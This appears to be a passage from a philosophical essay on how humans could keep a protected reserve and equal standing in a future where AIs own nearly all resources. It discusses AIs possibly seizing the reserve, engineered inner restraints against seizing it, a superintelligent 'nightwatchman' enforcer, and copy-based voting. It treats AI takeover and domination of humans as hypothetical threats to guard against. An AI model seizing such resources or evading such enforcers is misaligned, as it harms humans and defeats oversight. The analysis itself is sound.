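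Whether this would remove domination depends on how firm the motive is. A majority that merely likes the arrangement would still dominate humans, as a kind master dominates a slave. Simpson notes, however, that Pettit accepts one kind of inner restraint, the kind that disables a person as a phobia does. AIs that were incapable of deciding to seize the reserve would have no power to seize it at will. Sparrow doubts that a being with such limits would count as an agent, but Luck points out that most people are agents even though they cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun.

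In practice, it would be hard to make the restraint last. Each generation of AIs would have to build it into the next, and humans probably could not check whether they had. The restraint would also have to cover indirect routes, because an AI that could never attack Earth might still create another AI that could.

Shulman and Bostrom also worry that it may be wrong to design minds to accept terms that favour us. They compare it to genetically engineering children to have particular loyalties. Many people would object to that even if it were safe, because it shapes the child's will without engaging it. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. A child has a natural starting point that parents could leave alone, whereas a programmer has to give an AI some preferences. Engineered loyalty might also conflict with a child's other desires, whereas designers might be able to give AIs a respect for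 human interests that causes no inner conflict.

These are fair points about whether the minds would suffer, but they do less to show that the minds' consent means anything. Shulman and Bostrom think the case for protecting human privileges is stronger if the digital minds endorse those privileges. But an endorsement that designers produced on purpose is not independent evidence that the terms are fair, just as a slave's contentment would not show that his treatment was fair if his master had bred him to be content.

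It therefore matters a great deal what the designers ask of AIs. Parents teach children not to steal, and nobody thinks this makes the children's later honesty worthless. AIs with a strong disposition to leave a modest reserve alone would give up very little, and humans could defend the terms to them with arguments that don't depend on how the AIs were designed. AIs designed to want nothing except to serve us would be much closer to the contented slave, and humans would be dominating them.

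### An enforcer in every star system

Humanity could rely on one AI with a narrow job instead of on the goals of most AIs. In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people and property and does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a similar idea in 2022.

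The nightwatchman would hold overwhelming power in the star system that its probe settled. It would monitor heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligences, and every further probe would have to carry a copy of it. It would enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the inhabitants could govern themselves. If the code listed the reserve as human property, an AI trying to take it would meet resistance from the nightwatchman in its own system before it could launch anything.

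Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is well below one. With 10^20 star systems, each nightwatchman would need less than a one in 10^20 chance of ever failing. If they all shared one design, a single flaw could affect every system at once. Varying the designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. The nightwatchmen would also have to be in place before the first probe capable of winning a race for space sets out, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up.

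Roman republicans distinguished domination by private parties from domination by the state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A nightwatchman would protect humans from private domination by introducing something very like a state, stronger than anyone it governed. Forethought says that nobody should be able to challenge it, but on Pettit's view, people are free under a power only if they can challenge it.

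The best defence of the proposal is that a nightwatchman with no discretion would have no will for anyone to be subject to. It would protect people as a locked door does, without their needing its permission for anything. Simpson argues that people can never protect one another in this way, because they always decide whether to act, but he allows that machines perhaps could. Forethought's support depends on a similar condition, and it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

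But a superintelligence that has to recognise weapons nobody has yet invented must judge what counts as a threat. That gives it some discretion, so it cannot be as simple as a lock. More mechanical rules are easier to evade, and Forethought acknowledges this danger for a code that is too minimal.

Even a perfectly obedient nightwatchman would leave humans subject to whoever can change its code. Forethought suggests that legitimate authorities could update it, for example through a vote by everyone. If digital minds outnumbered humans a trillion to one, they could vote to remove the reserve from the list of protected property, and every nightwatchman would obey. A human veto over any change would prevent this, but it would also let humans block rules that everyone else urgently needed, and humans would then dominate the AIs.

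A narrower veto would be fairer. Under the United States Constitution, a large enough majority can change almost anything, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. A universal code could likewise require human consent for changes to the reserve and leave everything else to the general vote.

Such a clause would remove most of the domination if the nightwatchman could not exceed its instructions. The system's designers would have enormous power while building it, but they could not use that power at will afterwards. If the nightwatchman could exceed its instructions, the proposal would replace many possible masters with one that nobody could resist.

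### What self-rule would require

Keeping the AIs out is only part of governing a reserve. In "Two Concepts of Self-Determination", the political philosopher Iris Marion Young criticises the common idea that a people rules itself when outsiders leave it alone. Peoples who live close together constantly affect one another, and a stronger neighbour can control a weaker one without crossing its border. Young therefore understands self-determination as non-domination. A people should run its own affairs without anyone's permission, but those harmed by its decisions have a right to be heard. Both sides should then settle the matter through institutions in which each has a real say.

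Her account suits humans and AIs well, because no reserve near AI territory could be self-contained. Self-rule would therefore have to include a say in some decisions made outside the reserve, such as where the AIs may build solar collectors that could block Earth's sunlight. A right to be consulted would not be enough, since the AIs could ignore any objections. Humans would need the power to delay a project until an independent tribunal had ruled on it. Neither side could be allowed to appoint or remove the tribunal's members alone. The tribunal would also need someone to enforce its rulings against the AIs, so this part of self-rule depends on the checks described above.

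The AIs would have corresponding rights. They could complain about weapons on the reserve or the treatment of digital minds there, and humans could not dismiss this as interference. But the AIs could not require their approval for ordinary human laws, because a parliament that needed it for every bill would not be governing, even if the AIs had approved every bill for a million years.

Humanity's freedom would depend on supplies as much as on laws. If the AIs provided energy or medicine and could stop deliveries whenever they were displeased, people would learn to avoid displeasing them. The reserve should be able to produce its own essentials, even if buying them from the AIs would be cheaper, or at least store enough to survive a long dispute.

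Humans could also dominate one another. Young discusses the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a small Native nation in Utah whose leaders agreed in the 1990s to let power companies store nuclear waste on its reservation. The state objected, and so did some of the band's members. On a human reserve, whoever represented people to the AIs could become very powerful, particularly if the AIs preferred to deal with them. People would need to be able to remove those representatives and to take complaints to the tribunal without going through them.

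## Can humans and AIs be equals if AIs own almost everything?

Suppose every protection worked, so that no AI could interfere with the reserve or anyone living on it. Humans would be free from domination, but AIs might still regard them as a lower form of life. The AIs might leave humans' messages unread, exclude them from every shared institution and describe Earth as a wildlife park. Many people would object to this even though nobody had taken, or could take, anything from them.

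Their complaint would be about relational equality, the ideal that people stand to one another as equals. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, observes that defenders of inequality used to care less about who owned what than about who ranked above whom. People of higher rank thought they were entitled to give orders to those below them, shut them out and treat them with contempt. For Anderson, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify her actions by principles the other can accept, and both take it for granted that they will consult each other. Scheffler, in *What is Egalitarianism?*, likewise treats equality as an ideal for relationships and only secondarily as a way of dividing goods.

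On this view, what each side owns matters when it makes one side rank below the other, shuts it out or makes it dependent. A neighbour who owns the only well in the village is probably your superior, because you depend on them for water, but a neighbour who just has a much larger house need not be. Even if humans and AIs owned equal amounts, they would not be equals if one side despised the other.

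### Ranking without interference

In *The Pecking Order*, a short account of his 2023 book of the same name, Kolodny (2024) argues that people have a distinct objection to being put below someone in a social hierarchy. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks this can happen in three ways: someone may have power over you, have more power than you over third parties, or receive more respect and courtesy than you for no good reason. Only the first has to involve a threat of interference.

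To show the difference, Kolodny imagines a society in which drivers often pick up white hitchhikers but never Black ones. Refusing to give someone a lift doesn't interfere with their choices, yet white people clearly rank higher in this society. In another of his cases, the law condemns assaults on white people more strongly than assaults on Black people, but the punishments deter both equally well. Black people are therefore no less safe, but the law still treats them as inferior.

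AIs could treat humans the same way. Suppose their law punished killing a human as severely as killing a digital mind, and prevented both equally well, but called killing a digital mind murder and killing a human damage to a protected habitat. Humans would be as safe as digital minds but would still rank below them.

A difference in regard isn't always an insult. If AIs stopped reading human physics papers because they already knew everything in them, they would be judging the papers fairly. Ignoring humans' objections to a project that would darken their sky would be an insult, because people don't need to be good at physics to deserve a hearing about their own planet.

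It is less clear why safe and comfortable people should mind their rank. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, objects that Kolodny never explains which interest a claim against inferiority protects. If hierarchy is bad only for its effects, such as oppression and damaged self-respect, contented people on a secure reserve might have little to complain about. Kolodny's main defence is that we need this claim to fully explain convictions we are much surer of, such as that discrimination is wrong. Wilson (2024) offers a more practical reason in a review of Kolodny's book, also titled *The Pecking Order*. Treating people as equals assures them that we will not try to subordinate them later. Humans would have less reason to trust that any protection would last if AIs despised them.

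Kolodny also holds that only individuals can rank above or below one another, so a person cannot be the social inferior of a company or a state. He still objects to unchecked state power because the state consists of other people underneath "the robes and badges". A digital mind with a life of its own seems enough like an individual to count. But if a single AI system governed the cosmos with no individual behind it, humans might have Pettit's complaint about domination but not Kolodny's about inferiority.

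### The rising threshold of equal standing

Anderson thinks everyone should have enough, throughout their lives, to escape oppression and take part in society as an equal. She does not ask for equal wealth. In the United States, people need to be able to read English to meet this standard, but they don't need a doctorate in literature. In some other countries, they might need to read several languages. The threshold therefore depends on the society people live in as well as on their bodily needs.

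Anderson says people need to be able to function as human beings, as participants in a shared economy and as citizens. A modest reserve would cover food, shelter and education, but taking part in the economy could be much harder. Anderson argues that highly paid executives owe some of their productivity to the people who answer their phones, so they should see the economy's output as a joint product. AIs with no use for human labour would owe none of their productivity to people now working.

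Citizenship alongside AIs might require more and more resources as AIs grow richer. Suppose humans and AIs negotiate over new solar collectors, and checking a proposal for traps takes a millionth of the computing power used to write it. If AIs use one gigawatt to write the proposal, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, humans need a kilowatt to check it. If AIs use the output of a whole star, humans need 3.8 × 10^20 watts, more than 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The ratio is invented, but it shows how the resources needed for citizenship could outgrow any fixed reserve even if people lived and thought exactly as they do now.

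Humans would presumably rely on AI advisers to do this checking. Bostrom and colleagues warn of a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that a person's consent might count only if she had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the transaction. An adviser she can dismiss would help her deal with AIs as an equal, whereas a guardian might protect her better but could overrule her as a parent overrules a child.

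Instead of giving humans more, we could change the rules so that they need less. Anderson thinks income gaps matter less when it is hard to turn money into status or political influence. Britain limits what parties can spend on election campaigns, and an agreement could similarly limit the computing power each side uses in negotiations. Anderson also points out that disabled people have asked for changes to public spaces, because more money would not get a wheelchair up a flight of stairs. AIs could likewise conduct shared business in human languages and at a human pace.

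Waiting for humans to reply could be a large concession for AIs. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds might run a million times as fast as human ones. To such a mind, a one-day wait would feel like about 2,700 years. It could pause or work on something else in the meantime, but urgent decisions would still be a problem. If AIs accepted the delay, humans could be their equals with far fewer resources.

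### Two peoples who rarely meet

Humans and AIs could avoid most of these difficulties by having little to do with each other. Anderson's threshold is meant for members of a shared society, and Kolodny thinks people can be inferior or superior only if they have a genuine relationship, which is why he says a solitary hermit has no master. AIs in the nearest large galaxy would have to wait about five million years for an answer from Earth, so it is hard to see how humans could be their social inferiors. Those AIs could own billions of times as many stars as humans do without ranking above them, though humans might still complain that the division was unfair.

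The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal, have long resisted contact with outsiders. Indian law forbids anyone to come within about five nautical miles of their shore. A shopkeeper in Kolkata may own far more than an islander, but it would be odd to call the islander the shopkeeper's inferior, because they have no dealings with each other. The islander's relationship with the Indian state is different, because the islanders' isolation depends partly on a ban that the government could stop enforcing, whether or not they know the ban exists.

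Humans would have a similar relationship with any AIs that guarded the reserve or supplied its medicine, even if most other AIs were far away. Dependence does not always make people inferior. Singapore imports more than 90 percent of its food, from many countries that all want its money. But humans might depend on a single supplier and have nothing to sell it.

Kolodny accepts that inequalities of power can be harmless when people can easily escape them. Sharp adds that the design of institutions affects how easily people can escape a government, since more open borders would make it easier to leave. Humans would therefore be in a better position if they had several independent suppliers and somewhere else to go.

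Who chose the separation also matters. Anderson lists segregation among the things that people of higher rank have done to those below them. She argues that a group kept out of shops, theatres and workplaces has second-class citizenship even if its members can vote. Many American states claimed that separate schools for Black children could be equal, until the Supreme Court rejected the idea in 1954. Unequal holdings need not make humans inferior if they live apart from AIs because they prefer to, but if AIs confine them to the reserve, the separation itself gives humans a lower rank.

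Humans who wanted to live apart from AIs would also have to meet most of their own needs, so they might need a larger reserve than humans who were happy to rely on AIs for supplies, even if both groups had the same standard of living.

### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

Anderson thinks that, for most purposes, people can stand as equals without having equal amounts of anything. Voting is an exception, because every citizen is entitled to the same number of votes. If humans and AIs shared a democracy, that rule would soon leave humans powerless. A single digital mind whose copies doubled in number every day could outvote eight billion people after 33 days. Bostrom and colleagues point out that instead of copying itself in full, it could create minds that need fewer resources but still qualify to vote and share its opinions.

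They set out three options for a democracy in this position:

- It could deny some persons an equal vote, including digital minds that think and feel just as humans do.
- It could restrict the creation of new minds that would qualify to vote.
- It could let political power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for the most voters.

Paying to create new voters wastes resources and shuts out the poor. If AIs owned almost everything, it would also give them control of the government, so anyone who cares about political equality would have to choose between unequal votes and limits on new voters.

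One form of unequal voting would make voters split their vote with any copies or children they create. Today's voters and their existing children would start with one vote each. Shulman and Bostrom apply the same test to this rule as to limits on rapid reproduction. Humans would probably accept the rule for themselves if anyone could win an election by duplicating herself.

The rule is fair to new copies, which have the same opinions and interests as the original, but it becomes less fair as they lead separate lives. Suppose a mind with one vote makes 999 copies, leaving each of the thousand with a thousandth of a vote. Fifty years later, they may disagree about nearly everything, but each still counts for a thousandth as much as a neighbour who was never copied. Human families would have the same problem under this rule. If a family line doubled in size every generation, each member would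 have about a thousandth of a vote after ten generations. This would be a form of inherited rank, which egalitarians, as Anderson describes them, reject.

The starting numbers matter too. If the scheme began with eight billion human lines and one million AI lines, humans would hold 99.99 percent of the votes forever, even if digital minds came to outnumber them a trillion to one. Humans would be secure, but only because they had made the AIs politically inferior. Kolodny thinks people subject to a government's power should have an equal opportunity to influence it. Digital minds could demand the same of a government that humans controlled.

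Limiting the number of new voters would let everyone who already exists keep an equal vote. The limits would have to start early, because they would not help humans who were already a tiny minority. They would also restrict reproduction, although they could exempt minds that were unable to qualify for a vote. Designing minds to be unfit for citizenship seems worse than limiting how many minds are created.

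Humans and AIs would have less to fight over if they decided fewer things together. Each group could govern itself, with equal votes for its members, and shared decisions could require a majority in both groups. Belgium has a similar rule for certain laws on the structure of the state, which need a majority in each language group in parliament even though Dutch speakers outnumber French speakers there.

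If there were a trillion AIs for every human, this would still give one human's vote a trillion times the weight of one AI's. Kolodny finds unequal power less objectionable when it covers only a limited range of matters, which is another reason to confine any human veto to the reserve.

Equal votes would not guarantee equal influence. Kolodny wants substantial limits on wealth inequality in a democracy because, as Sharp explains, people can convert wealth into influence. A democracy that included AIs that owned almost everything could hardly stay within those limits, which gives humans another reason to share as little government with them as possible.

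### If some AIs matter more than humans

The case for equality so far assumes that humans and AIs have equal moral status. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being whose moral status is higher than a human's. The same benefit would count for more if it went to a super-patient, even one that, unlike a super-beneficiary, gets no more out of resources than a human does. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks such beings are possible, since moral status depends on psychological capacities that could exceed ours. If a super-patient had ten times a human's status, sparing it one hour of pain would matter as much as sparing a human ten hours of similar pain. Others think humans already have full moral status, which no being can exceed.

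Defenders of equality often appeal to a range property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) explains that people can all have such a property even if they have the underlying capacity to different degrees. A village just inside the French border is as much in France as Paris is. John Rawls thought the relevant property was being able to form a conception of the good and having a sense of justice. On this view, an AI with a far subtler sense of justice than ours would still be our equal.

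This reply requires an explanation of why greater capacities stop mattering once someone has enough of them. Humans draw an important line between themselves and mice, and AIs might see an equally important one between themselves and humans. It is also hard to find a property that all humans have, including those with severe cognitive disabilities, but that mice lack. If the minimum is low enough to include nearly all humans, it may also include enormous numbers of fairly simple digital minds, which would then have a claim to equal treatment.

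The history of such claims is a reason for suspicion. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in the eighteenth century that people mistook the inequality around them for a fact of nature, then used it to justify the institutions that had produced it. The Haitian scholar Anténor Firmin showed in 1885 that the scientists who ranked human races had started from their conclusion and chosen measurements to fit it. An AI that owned a million stars could reason in a similar circle, using them to build itself a much greater mind and then arguing that such a mind deserved a million stars. Humans could reply that they might have had equally great minds if they had owned the stars.

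But people defended the old hierarchies with false beliefs about what women, enslaved people and the poor could do, whereas a superintelligence really would have greater abilities. We can't conclude from those past errors that no being could ever matter more than a human.

An advocate of equality can still deny that higher status brings a right to rule. If an AI's pain counted ten times as much as a human's, the AI would have the stronger claim to the last dose of a painkiller, but no right to the human's obedience. Hospitals treat the most urgent cases first without giving those patients authority over the others. Higher status would help AIs most in a conflict over something both sides badly needed, and AIs with 10^20 stars would seldom need anything that people on Earth had.
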